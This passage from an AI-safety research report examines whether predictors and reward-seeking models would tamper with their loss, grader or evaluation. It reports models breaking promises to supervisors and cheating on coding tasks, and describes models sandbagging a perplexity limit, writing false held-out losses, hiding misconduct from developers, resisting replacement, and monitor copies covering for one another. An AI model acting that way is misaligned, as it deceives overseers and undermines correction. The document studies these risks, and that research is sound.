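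One of the agents, the prediction-seeking agent, scores 1 when it correctly predicts its next input and 0 otherwise, and it chooses actions to maximize its score over a long horizon. In this report's terms, it is gap-minimizing with a wide scope. Ring and Orseau argue that it will program the box to produce a predictable sequence and stop receiving observations from the world.

Their argument depends on how many mistakes the agent must make to become convinced of something. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities, by weight. If environments that contain a delusion box had an eighth of the initial weight, about three mistakes would be enough to convince the agent that it was in one of them. Identifying the exact environment, if it was complicated, might take a thousand. So the agent learns that it has a box long before it can predict the world, and from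 then on every real observation risks a mistake that it can avoid by using the box.

The reinforcement-learning agent in the same paper uses the box too, and for that agent Ring and Orseau give a threshold. If r is the average reward it expects without the box, it will use the box at the latest when its confidence that there is one exceeds

1/(2 − r)

With an average reward of 0.5, this is 67%, and with 0.9 it is 91%. As in the one-token example, an agent that already does well honestly must be more confident before it switches.

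The reinforcement learner can set its reward to 1 and still observe everything else, but the prediction-seeking agent has to replace the observations themselves, so it can no longer see the world. Losing sight of the world becomes a problem when the environment can rewrite the agent's code. To keep predicting correctly, the agent has to protect itself from being rewritten. That requires information about the world, and gathering information means making mistakes. Ring and Orseau call this the agent's "cruel dilemma". Only a knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the box, because it learns most from observations it failed to predict.

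Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments rather than rigorous theorems. They also write the goal into the agent by hand, so the results show what an agent with a gap-minimizing objective would do once it had the means. Whether training would produce that objective remains open. A language model in pretraining has no delusion box, since its next input is the recorded text regardless of what it predicts.

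### Training on text that already exists

Ordinary pretraining is consequence-blind because the model's outputs have no effect on the data it is scored against. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) separates this property from two others that are also called short-sightedness. A model might not think about the future at all, or it might think about the future but place no value on being accurate later. Pretraining encourages neither. Working out how an opponent would respond helps a model predict the next move in a record of a chess game, so thinking ahead improves even the immediate prediction. But the model gains nothing by choosing a prediction for its effects, because the prediction doesn't change the data.

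In a comment on the post, Caspar Oesterheld illustrated the difference with a small model. The model predicts a value z1 from an input x, then predicts a second value z2 from x and the true z1. One component, f, processes x for both predictions, while g1 predicts z1 and g2 predicts z2. Training adjusts g1 only to reduce the loss on z1 and g2 only to reduce the loss on z2, but it adjusts f to reduce both.

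Suppose z1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a 0, z2 is always 0. After a 1, z2 is equally likely to be any of eight values, so a predictor that gives the true probabilities has a loss of ln 8, or 2.08 nats, on z2. Averaged over both cases, its loss is 0.69 nats on z1 and 1.04 on z2, or 1.73 in total. If g1 instead gives 0 a probability of 0.99 to try to make the second step easier, the average loss on z1 rises to 2.31 nats. The loss on z2 stays at 1.04 because the record contains a 1 just as often as before. The total is now 3.35 nats, and the update pushes g1 back towards the true probabilities.

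Oesterheld's other example is about passing messages. Here z1 is the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, z2 is the eleventh, 89, and g2 is too small to work out 89 from scratch. g1 could help by answering 55.0000000000034. The last two digits give the ninth number, 34, so g2 would only have to add 55 and 34. Training doesn't lead to this trick, because g2 receives the true 55 instead of g1's answer, and the extra digits make g1's own prediction slightly worse.

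Training puts no pressure on f to manipulate g1, but this depends on teacher forcing. If g2 received g1's output during training and the gradient could flow back through that output, f would come under such pressure.

Bengio and colleagues require this absence in their design and call the requirement consequence-invariant training. It applies to how developers choose between versions of a model as well as to gradient updates. If developers released several versions and kept whichever made the smallest errors in use, they would be selecting for versions that make the world easier to predict, even if each version had trained on fixed text. The design therefore allows developers to choose between versions only by measurements on the fixed dataset. *AI Safety* (2026) contrasts this with current frontier models, whose training rewards outputs for their downstream effects. That is true of the reinforcement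 learning that follows pretraining, but pretraining on old text already comes close to meeting the requirement.

Blind training doesn't guarantee a blind model, though. A loss-directed model could come through pretraining intact and meet its first opportunity to tamper later.

### Preparing for later tokens inside the network

In one sense a language model gives up accuracy now for accuracy later, but this is different from being willing to change the text. When a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) processes a token, it stores internal results that later positions can use. Training on the loss at later tokens therefore also adjusts the computation at earlier ones, as it does with Oesterheld's f. For example, after reading "The Eiffel Tower", a model may start retrieving the tower's location, even though the next word is probably "is".

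*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) measures how much of this preparation is deliberate. It distinguishes "pre-caching", where a model computes things it doesn't need yet, from "breadcrumbs", where computations that help with the current token also happen to help later. The paper compares a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained in the ordinary way with one whose training didn't adjust earlier computations to reduce the loss on later tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 nats and the other 3.40, while a model that couldn't look up earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Nearly all the benefit of earlier computation was therefore available without pre-caching, at least at that size.

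The same researchers built an artificial task that is very hard without preparation, and the ordinary model did pre-cache on it. In one version its error was 0.003, against 1.03 for the restricted model, which did little better than always answering zero. With natural text, the advantage of pre-caching was greater in larger models, the largest of which had 2.8 billion parameters. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* had reported the same trend from informal experiments, without publishing figures.

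Later work has looked at how far ahead models prepare and where in the network they do it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that on text from artificial grammars, the computation before the first output mostly concerned the next few tokens, but on path-finding problems it also held information about much later steps. According to *Where's the Plan?*, a network can contain information that would support a plan without having a specific place where planning happens. Whether such a place forms depends on the network's architecture and size.

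A pre-caching model uses some of its computation to prepare for later positions, but this doesn't change the recorded text that serves as its labels. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a loss-directed predictor would care only about one token. Training updates favor low loss across the whole document, and in the worked example a document of a thousand tokens was enough to bring the threshold below 1%.

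### When models write the training data

A growing share of the text used to train models is written by other models. What a model writes today may end up in its successors' training data, or in its own if training continues. The data then depends on the model's behaviour, which weakens the argument from fixed text.

How much weaker depends on the arrangement. If a model trains on text that an earlier model wrote, that text is already fixed, so the current updates still don't reward influencing it. Bengio and colleagues argue that their own design doesn't reward attempts to manipulate future data, because the current run uses a fixed dataset. However, a model that already cared about its successors' loss could lower it by writing text that is easy to predict.

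The loop is tighter when a model trains directly on its own samples. In the example with z1 and z2, a model that gives 0 a probability of 0.99 would mostly write zeros. Its expected loss on its own text would be about 0.08 nats, compared with 1.73 for honest prediction of the original record. But plain cross-entropy training doesn't push the model towards such predictable text. The gradient for each sample is p − y, and if the model draws y from its own probabilities p, the average of y is p and the average gradient is zero. The probabilities change only through random variation in the samples, although over many rounds this can make the text less varied. A systematic push towards predictable text requires a process that compares outcomes, such as reinforcement learning or developers keeping the versions with the lowest loss.

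The loop also makes it unclear what an honest prediction would be. The bank-run forecaster matches the facts at three values, but a model that predicts its own next word matches them at every value, because the word is drawn from whatever probabilities the model outputs. The instruction "predict the text accurately" therefore doesn't determine which probabilities to output. janus considers this a problem for current models, and reports that larger ones often notice they are generating text rather than predicting an existing document, because generated text drifts away from anything in the training data. Some readers were sceptical and asked for a reproducible demonstration. One argued that training would penalize a model for writing that it was a language model unless its training text contained such statements, but web text now contains a great many of them.

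Developers could filter out model-written text, but a model trained only on human writing can still drift when it generates text. They could also add more model-written text, chosen to show how a language model ought to behave. janus notes that a model might then conclude that it differs from the models in its data and should act differently.

### Whether general ability would extend to tampering

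Training on fixed text gives a predictor no practice at tampering and no reward for it. People disagree about whether a sufficiently capable predictor would need either one to tamper. In *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* (2022), working notes posted on a forum, Lauro Langosco argued that it might not. He uses "consequentialist" to mean a system that pursues its objective by considering a wide range of actions and doesn't ignore any route to success, including manipulative answers and hacking its own hardware.

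Langosco's default assumption, which he says he isn't confident in, is that if a capable predictor later becomes able to gain more resources by hacking its hardware, it will use that ability for prediction. One objection is that gradient descent on a fixed dataset never rewards such actions and so never teaches them. He replies that the predictor already makes thousands of decisions a second about which inputs to attend to, which computations to run first and when to stop thinking, and that training has shaped all of these to serve prediction. He thinks using the new ability for prediction too would be the natural way to extend what the model has learned.

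A commenter objected that Langosco had started with a finished consequentialist and put it in a box, whereas developers fit models to past observations. The objection rests on a distinction between two loss functions. Let R(m, n) be the expected loss of predictor n on the data that the world produces when people are using predictor m. The first function is

L(m) = R(m, m)

which is the loss that a predictor gets in the world it helps to create. A model that minimized L would have every reason to make that world simple. The second is

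L\*(m) = R(m, m) − min over n of R(m, n)

which subtracts the loss of the best possible predictor for the same world. Making the world simpler lowers both terms, so it brings no advantage. The commenter argued that ordinary training works more like L\*, because the gradient takes the data as given.

In the bank-run example, L and L\* favour different forecasts. Announcing a 97% chance of a run gives an L of 0.25 nats, and announcing 90% gives 0.33, so L favours 97%. But in the world created by the 97% forecast, the actual chance of a run is about 94%, and forecasting 94% in that same world would lower the loss by about 0.015 nats. That difference is L\* at 97%. At 90% the forecast is exactly right, so L\* is zero.

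Langosco didn't accept that L\* is safe, because a model could bring it to zero by taking over its input channel and filling it with random noise, which no predictor could predict better than chance. The commenter replied that gradient descent wouldn't stay at such a point. If a model has made its inputs almost random, it can use its remaining effort either to add noise or to predict the little signal left. The gradient reinforces only prediction, which leads away from total noise. Similarly, L\* is zero for the bank-run forecaster at 60%, but training moves the forecaster away from that point after the slightest deviation.

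Langosco also suggested that a model might bring L\* below zero by acquiring more computing power than the rival predictors in the comparison. The commenter answered that the comparison should use rivals with the same extra power.

This part of the dispute doesn't matter for pretraining. If the data is fixed, R doesn't depend on which predictor people are using, and L and L\* differ only by a constant. Langosco said he had meant fixed data all along. He worried that a sufficiently intelligent model could work out how to affect its data on the first attempt, without trial and error.

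The commenter's main reply was that gradient descent would produce unskilled planners before it produced one that intelligent, if it ever did. An unskilled planner will sometimes wrongly decide that it isn't in training, or that it's time to act, and will distort a prediction to influence something. The distorted prediction has a high loss with nothing to offset it, so the update weakens whatever produced it. In the worked example, a failed attempt has a loss of 20 nats, compared with 2 for honest prediction. Training could in principle make the planner more careful instead of removing it, but the commenter thought a network could much more easily learn not to make such plans than learn to make them without ever getting caught.

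Langosco answered that a planner needn't make these mistakes. While it is weak, it doesn't know any way to lower its loss except by predicting. Once it understands its situation, it behaves well on purpose until it can interfere successfully, and by then it is too late to correct it. The commenter pointed out that many other strange models would pass training just as easily. For example, a model that predicts perfectly in training and shows a picture of a paperclip everywhere else would also have a low loss, but nobody expects training to produce one. The fact that a model would pass training isn't a reason to expect that model in particular, so Langosco still needs to explain how gradient descent would produce the planner.

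The commenter has the stronger argument about clumsy planners, and most planners would presumably be clumsy at first. But the correction works only on attempts that make a scored prediction worse. If a model can tamper by running a command while its prediction stays the same, a failed attempt may not reduce its accuracy. F then equals H in the formula, and any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. Pretraining on fixed text doesn't offer such a command, but agents that use tools during reinforcement learning often have one. For them, protection against tampering has to come from monitoring and penalties instead of the prediction loss.

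### One episode or all of them

The motive depends heavily on scope, so it matters which scope training produces. In the 2019 discussion, Dai first feared that gradient descent might settle on an oracle that cares about later episodes, where an episode is one round of question, answer and update. He later thought this unlikely, because a network that looks far ahead probably has an internal setting for how far, and gradient descent would lower that setting whenever the network gave a worse answer now to do better on later ones.

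Hubinger was less sure. Developers who keep or discard whole models based on their performance over many episodes would directly reward caring about more than one episode. Even without that, he thought, training might find agents that care about more than one episode more easily. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to value later rewards within an episode, and the end of the episode is an artificial boundary set by the training program. If the agent's actions have effects that outlast the episode, the natural generalization is to keep caring about what happens after it ends.

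Dai's correction works only if the model at some point trades current accuracy for later accuracy, which never happens on fixed text. A predictor that cares about one document and one that cares about every later document make the same predictions and get the same updates, so inductive biases determine which one pretraining produces.

A 2026 discussion of reward-seeking models addresses the same question for reinforcement learning. It distinguishes models that seek reward only in the current episode from models that seek it for every copy that shares their weights, or for some still broader self. The second kind is much closer to a schemer because it has a reason to cooperate with other copies, hide misconduct so that developers keep using it, and resist replacement. A model that cares only about its current episode loses nothing if developers withdraw it afterwards.

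Early in reinforcement learning, the wider scope may come more naturally. Text about AI usually refers to a model by a single name, as though all its copies were one individual, and developers also train the model to have a consistent character. A model that starts to seek reward might therefore seek it for everything that shares its name.

Training works against this only if episodes affect one another. One example is a method called confessions, in which a model finishes a task and then, in a separate episode, earns reward for honestly reporting how it did so. A model that cares about reward in all its episodes might conceal a trick that earned undeserved reward, because developers who learned of it would fix the flaw that allowed it. Concealing the trick lowers the model's reward in the confession episode, so the update discourages concealment. The model could come to care about reward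 in fewer episodes, or it could still care about all of them and learn not to show it during training. The first outcome might need only a small change, since the model would still care about reward, just in fewer episodes.

The discussion's lead author tentatively puts 55% on near-future reward-seekers caring only about the current episode, 25% on them caring about more than that and hiding it, and 20% on them caring about more and not hiding it. These personal estimates assume that the model seeks reward. They also rest on a forecast that episodes will begin to interact once developers train several copies together on shared code, which current training seems to lack. Even a model that cares only about the current episode might not stay that way, because deployed copies can leave notes for one another, and a model that cares about its current reward has little reason to resist gradually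 caring about later reward as well.

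## Evaluation, and use without any loss

Comparing honest prediction with tampering makes sense only if there is a loss for the model to lower, and for most of the text a finished model handles, there isn't one. In training, the program computes a loss and uses it to change the weights. In evaluation, it computes a loss on text that the developers held out of training, but doesn't change the weights. In use, people type a prompt and read the output, and usually nobody computes a loss.

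The network receives tokens and returns probabilities whether it is being trained, tested or used. The steps that turn this into training or a test come afterwards, outside the network, so a model can tell these situations apart only from clues in the text, such as a user's question or a passage that looks like part of a known test.

| Situation | Text-matching | Gap-minimizing | Stored-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
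| Training | Predicts the training text | The same, unless it can change the label | The same, unless it can change the label or the recorded number |
| Evaluation | Predicts the held-out text | The same, unless it can change the held-out file | The same, unless it can change the file or the result |
| Use | Predicts the text that it takes the prompt to come from | Depends on what it counts as the label | Depends on how it values a missing record |

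### A goal about loss when there is no label

Suppose a user types "So long and thanks for". No recorded token follows, so the formulas for all three objectives contain a y or a V that refers to nothing.

An old forum question about GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, raises the same difficulty for the training objective itself. The questioner asked what it would look like if GPT-3 had learned the wrong goal. Presumably it would do much worse on some new prompt than it did in training, as measured by its training objective. That objective has to be defined for prompts outside the training data, and the questioner couldn't find a satisfactory definition. "Predict the next word" is vague. "Predict the next word, supposing this is a random sample from GPT-3's dataset" is closer to what the developers did, but it leaves performance on any other prompt undefined, so GPT-3 could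 never count as having learned the wrong goal.

One reply accepted the definition based on the dataset. It said that for a prompt outside the data, there is no fact about what training signal GPT-3 received, only about what signal it would have received if developers had trained it on that prompt. The reply suggested asking what kind of model the developers wanted and why training should have produced it. That is sensible advice for developers, but it doesn't help predict a model that already has a goal about its loss, because that model's behavior depends on how its goal extends to a prompt with no label.

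A loss-minimizing agent could act as if it were still in training when there is no loss. The agent described by Hubinger and colleagues tracks what the training set contains "conditional on being in training", a condition they add because no training set exists once people are using the model. It treats the user's prompt as a passage from the training set and predicts how the passage continues, so it behaves much as it did in training.

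The condition can still change an answer. Suppose the developers stopped collecting text at the end of 2025, and a prompt begins with a match report dated November 2026. A page with that date could be in the training file only if it were fiction, a forecast or a mistake, so the agent should continue it as one of those. A model that predicts web pages in general would write an ordinary match report.

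A model might also reach this behaviour through uncertainty, since developers sometimes train on conversations with users. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that someone will later compute a loss on its answer, and it doesn't care what happens otherwise. It then minimizes

0.01 × E[−ln p(y)]

The factor of 0.01 doesn't change the best p, but it makes a prediction that saves 2 nats worth only 0.02, so almost any other motive could outweigh it. Redwood Research discusses the corresponding question for models that seek reward and says the answer is genuinely ambiguous. It considers it quite plausible that these models would act as though they were in training, and notes that developers might resolve the ambiguity by continuing to train them while people use them.

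A loss-directed model that is certain nobody will compute a loss might also be indifferent to what it outputs, because every output is equally good by its own standard. It would probably still write fluent text, because a network doesn't need a reason to run the computations that training built into it. However, its main goal would no longer give it a reason to prefer a helpful answer to a harmful one, so weaker motives could determine which it gives.

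Or the model might try to get a low loss recorded. Whether a stored-loss model would do this depends on V₀, the loss value it gives to an empty record. If V₀ is zero, having no record is as good as having a perfect one, and the model has no reason to seek a test. If V₀ is 5 nats, the model would gain 4.9 nats by persuading someone to test it on very repetitive text, where its loss is 0.1 nats. The person who asked about GPT-3 noticed a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where a model that wants reward after training has ended might have to convince people to start updating its weights again. Training can't determine V₀ because every prediction it scores has a loss, so networks that differ only in V₀ get identical updates.

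A gap-minimizing model has a stranger option. In use, the program samples a token from the model's probabilities and adds it to the text. If the model counts that token as the label, its expected loss is

−Σ p(token) ln p(token)

The loss a model expects is the entropy of its own prediction, which is zero whenever the model is certain of the next word, whatever that word is. A model with the goal of minimizing this loss could therefore succeed perfectly by repeating "the" forever. A text-matching model avoids this because it leaves its own influence out of the calculation, though it still needs some rule for which text it is predicting.

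Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could have prediction as its goal. The goal may be built into the weights, or the weights may contain only a pointer to it, which the model resolves using what it has learned about the world. They mostly treat the two together, since both kinds of model predict well. But the puzzle about use without a loss is mainly a problem for the pointer version. A model with the goal built in can keep predicting when there is no label, whereas a model whose goal is "whatever my training process scores" needs some interpretation of that goal when nothing is scoring it.

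### What an evaluation can change

A held-out loss can't reinforce anything within a training run, because the program doesn't use it to update the weights. If a model got a zero recorded as its held-out loss, the next training step would be the same. The evaluation affects the model through people, who use the results to decide which version to keep, train further or release.

Suppose engineers have saved two versions of a model, with held-out losses of 2.00 and 2.05 nats, and plan to keep the better one. The worse version finds a way to write to the results file. If it has a stored-loss objective, it has reason to write a zero. This would be a poor way to survive, because no model predicts unseen text perfectly and the engineers would look for the fault. If its objective is instead to be kept, it has reason to write a believable loss, such as 1.98.

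These motives also differ when the engineers use something other than the loss, such as a safety test, to decide which model to keep. A model that wants to be kept then has reason to influence the test and ignore the loss, while a model that cares about its stored loss still wants that loss to be low.

### Models that want developers to keep them

*Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 Redwood Research essay, names a family of motives that includes this one. "Fitness" has roughly its biological meaning. A fitness-seeker wants to influence how the AI behaves once it is in use, or wants something that leads almost directly to that influence, such as reward. A schemer also seeks this influence, but only for what the influence lets it do later. *Fitness-Seekers* considers fitness-seeking motives plausible, though not inevitable, because one simple goal can cover every training environment without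 the extra reasoning a schemer needs.

The essay describes models that seek reward for the current episode, models that seek the "return" on a single action, and models that seek influence in deployment even at the cost of reward. An episode is a set of actions that share a reward. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow an action, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ...

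Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1.05 one step later adds only 0.945 to the return. A model that seeks the return would take a reward of 1 now, while a model that seeks total reward for the episode would take the 1.05 later. When developers give a single undiscounted reward at the end, as they commonly do with language models, the two models behave identically.

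Episodes and returns come from reinforcement learning, and pretraining has no exact equivalent. Each token has its own label and loss, and no later reward flows back to an earlier prediction. The algorithm doesn't define episodes, though one could call a token or a document an episode. The closest pretraining counterpart to these reward-seeking models is a loss-directed model with a narrow scope.

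Influence-seeking doesn't depend on reinforcement learning in the same way, because developers can select a pretrained model by its held-out loss or any other criterion. But Redwood Research thinks influence-seekers could outcompete reward-seekers because influence-seekers will sacrifice reward to stay in use. In pretraining on fixed text, a comparable sacrifice would be a worse prediction, which leads only to an update that corrects it. An influence-seeker would therefore have to predict as well as any other model until it reached a situation where something else helped it survive.

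Redwood Research proposes "honest tests" to find reward-seekers. Developers truthfully offer a model full control of its weights and training process in an isolated container, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. For a predictor, developers could offer control of the loss record. A stored-loss model would have reason to set the recorded loss to zero. An influence-seeker would decline, since accepting might stop the developers from releasing it, and a text-matching model would have no use for the offer. The test could expose a model that cares about the recorded loss, but it couldn't distinguish one that cares about the text from one that wants to be released.

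The model also has to believe the offer. It might expect the developers to interrupt it and train the behaviour away. If they do train against failures, it may learn to distrust such offers. Redwood Research warns that removing easily noticed reward-seekers could leave influence-seekers or schemers in their place.

The difference also matters when developers use one copy of a model to monitor another. A model that seeks reward for its current episode has little reason to cover up the other copy's misconduct, because the case might be a training example that rewards reporting. An influence-seeker might stay silent even with no reward for doing so, if it expects a report to make the developers withdraw the model.

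### Perplexity as a limit on capability

A held-out loss may soon decide more than which version a company keeps. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using it to compare AI developers and to set shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

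In the earlier five-token passage, the average loss was 1.30 nats, which gives a perplexity of about 3.7. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.7 equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss, and OpenAI reports its results in that form.

According to Pachocki, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on text from OpenAI's own codebase, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, these are perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, estimates that log-perplexity on this test fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since.

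Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people and pointed to perplexity as a measure. If an industry standard or a regulator adopted such a limit, a company's permission to build or release a model could depend on the model's held-out loss.

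Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. One is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability measure. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable, scoring 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would stop the less capable model first.

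Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. The comparison of gradients adds to this concern, since reinforcement learning can strengthen an action because it changed the score, which cross-entropy training on fixed text cannot do. Third, the measure is easy to game.

### Gaming by developers and gaming by models

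Kaplan describes how developers could game a limit by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. They would avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens that occur.

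A less obvious version would be enough to get around a perplexity limit. Suppose one test token in 200 contains a Z, and developers train the model to give each of these a probability of one in a billion. The loss on each such token is 20.7 nats, which raises the average by about 0.10, so a model that would otherwise score 0.68 scores 0.78. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. They still favour a perplexity limit, partly because they expect people to notice the worst gaming.

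Perplexity can differ between companies' models without any gaming. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If a word has a total loss of 1.4 nats, its perplexity is 4.1 when it is a single token, but 2.0 when the same loss is spread over two tokens. People at OpenAI replied that this is easy to adjust for, for instance by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. It is less clear how to treat a company that changes its tokenizer or training objective for its own reasons. Larsen and colleagues doubt that auditors could always tell whether such a change counts as gaming.

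None of this requires the model to have a goal. A model would game the evaluation by changing its own result, and under a capability limit, the direction of the change would depend on what the model wants. A stored-loss model would still want the lowest possible number, even if that number stopped its release. A model that wants to be released would have reason to do worse on purpose. If a loss below 0.70 blocked release and its result would otherwise be 0.68, it could reach 0.71 without access to the results file by lowering the probability it gives each recorded token by about 3%.

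This would be hard to learn and maintain during pretraining. A model that did worse on all text would also do worse on its training text, and the updates would correct it, so it would have to recognize the test passages and hold back only there, within a single pass through the network. A test taken from one company's codebase might be easier to recognize than a random web page, and Pachocki himself expects models to become more aware of evaluation and training. Engineers would see a gap between the training loss and the held-out loss, but they might blame it on memorization, the usual cause. The extra training that Larsen and colleagues suggest for auditors could also help here, since a few updates on similar code would push the model back towards its honest probabilities, unless it could tell that code apart from the test.

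## What experiments on trained models show

Most experiments on whether a model pursues its score use models trained with reinforcement learning. Researchers have tested pure predictors much less, and mostly for related properties, such as whether they steer their own future data.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model whose goal is a good grade behaves like one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tell the two apart by changing what the model believes about its grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

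Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may take it for a test. In one transcript, a model decided that a stated grader preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. In another, a model chose what users wanted because it thought graders would reward that. So the team used the ordinary next-token loss to fine-tune the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat the preference as an established fact. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on it, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them.

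A single belief would still be ambiguous. Suppose a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and starts writing them. It may have concluded that users like them too. The team therefore trains two copies on opposite conflicts. In one, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and in the other the preferences are reversed. The measure is

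grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the grader prefers loops)

A general tendency to use comprehensions raises both rates equally, so it doesn't change the gap between them. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference where it conflicts with the users'.

The team applied this to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, while the gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The grader's lead clearly grew on short Python problems, but results were mixed on two of the other main tests.

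Another version of the experiment set honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and then couldn't complete its coding task without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks while leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), make changes in a rate p near 0% or 100% comparable with changes in the middle.

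| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards finished tasks hardly changed its behaviour, while learning that the grader rewards honesty changed it drastically. One would expect this from a model that already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, perhaps because both made honesty more salient. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

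To check the method, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known party. On short Python problems the method identified the right party each time, but on three other tests the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The team also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning until they cheated on coding tasks. This training raised the average grader gap for comprehensions from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research already had the independent impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

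These checks make a positive result fairly credible. A null result would be harder to interpret, because the team had to revise its documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. The o3 trend also comes from a single run. Even the early checkpoint had undergone some reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't measure a pure predictor.

The grader gap also doesn't show exactly what the model wants. A belief about what the grader rewards would change the model's behavior whether it wanted approval, a high stored number, or continued use by developers. The definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers seeking reward as an end and as a means.

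### Why more training tasks might favour reward-seeking

A toy model posted on a forum in 2026 offers one explanation for the trend. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about reward and those in which it doesn't. Let p be the share of attempts with such reasoning, s their average reward, and l the average reward of the rest, which depends on skills specific to the task. The expected reward is

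ps + (1 − p)l

If training follows the gradient of this expression, the log-odds of p grow at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(s − l), and the log-odds of l at a rate proportional to (1 − p)l(1 − l). Suppose the model reasons about reward in one attempt in a thousand (p = 0.001), and that this helps, with s at 0.6 and l at 0.4. The first rate is then about 0.0002 and the second about 0.24, so the task-specific skill improves about 1,200 times as fast and catches up before reasoning about reward becomes common.

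Now suppose there are a thousand tasks, and that the habit of reasoning about reward carries over fully between them while the specific skills don't carry over at all. The first rate becomes 0.2 and the second stays at 0.24, so reward-seeking can now spread while it still has an advantage. In the toy model's simulations, the number of tasks needed for this rises as the initial share p falls, which is the relationship called the "scaling law".

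The toy model assumes that reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers at least as well as specific skills, and the result depends on both assumptions. Its author warns against taking the details seriously and proposes first measuring, in small language models, how much this reasoning helps and how well it transfers.

Pretraining might be different under the same equations, because reward-seeking spreads only if s is greater than l. If thinking about its loss gives a predictor no advantage over thinking about the text, s is no greater than l, and more varied text wouldn't help loss-seeking spread.

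### Whether a chatbot is still predicting a character

A model that is neither a reward-seeker nor a straightforward assistant might still be a predictor, writing whatever it expects its assistant character to write. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, an April 2026 research note co-written by Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, tested how much Qwen3-32B, a chat model from Alibaba, still works this way. The model isn't a pure predictor, because it has had further training after pretraining.

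The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 synthetic documents reporting that Qwen3 holds some false belief, for instance about the role of lipoic acid in an enzyme. The documents also made clear that the belief is false. If the network is predicting Qwen3, it should reproduce the mistake when its instructions identify it as Qwen3 and answer correctly when they identify it as Claude. If it has the assistant's goals instead, it should use everything it has learned and answer correctly in both cases.

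For most of the harmless beliefs, the model repeated the error more often as Qwen3 than as Claude. It did this much less for beliefs that could hurt a user, such as a mistake about when a toxic compound forms. When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training the model on them, it accepted that Qwen3 held the false belief but didn't adopt it.

In another experiment, the researchers taught the model facts from 2025, along with the claim that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. If the model predicted Qwen3 faithfully, it would say it didn't know these facts. It declined to answer for that reason 5% of the time as Qwen3, 2% as Claude and 17% when told to role-play Qwen3. The researchers had expected a much stronger effect and consider the study a negative result overall.

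Even the moderate effect has another explanation, since the model may read "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to play that role. The experiment also covers only one side of the question. It tests for traces of a text-matching objective after further training, and neither of its hypotheses involves a model that cares about its loss.

### Giving a model control of its reward

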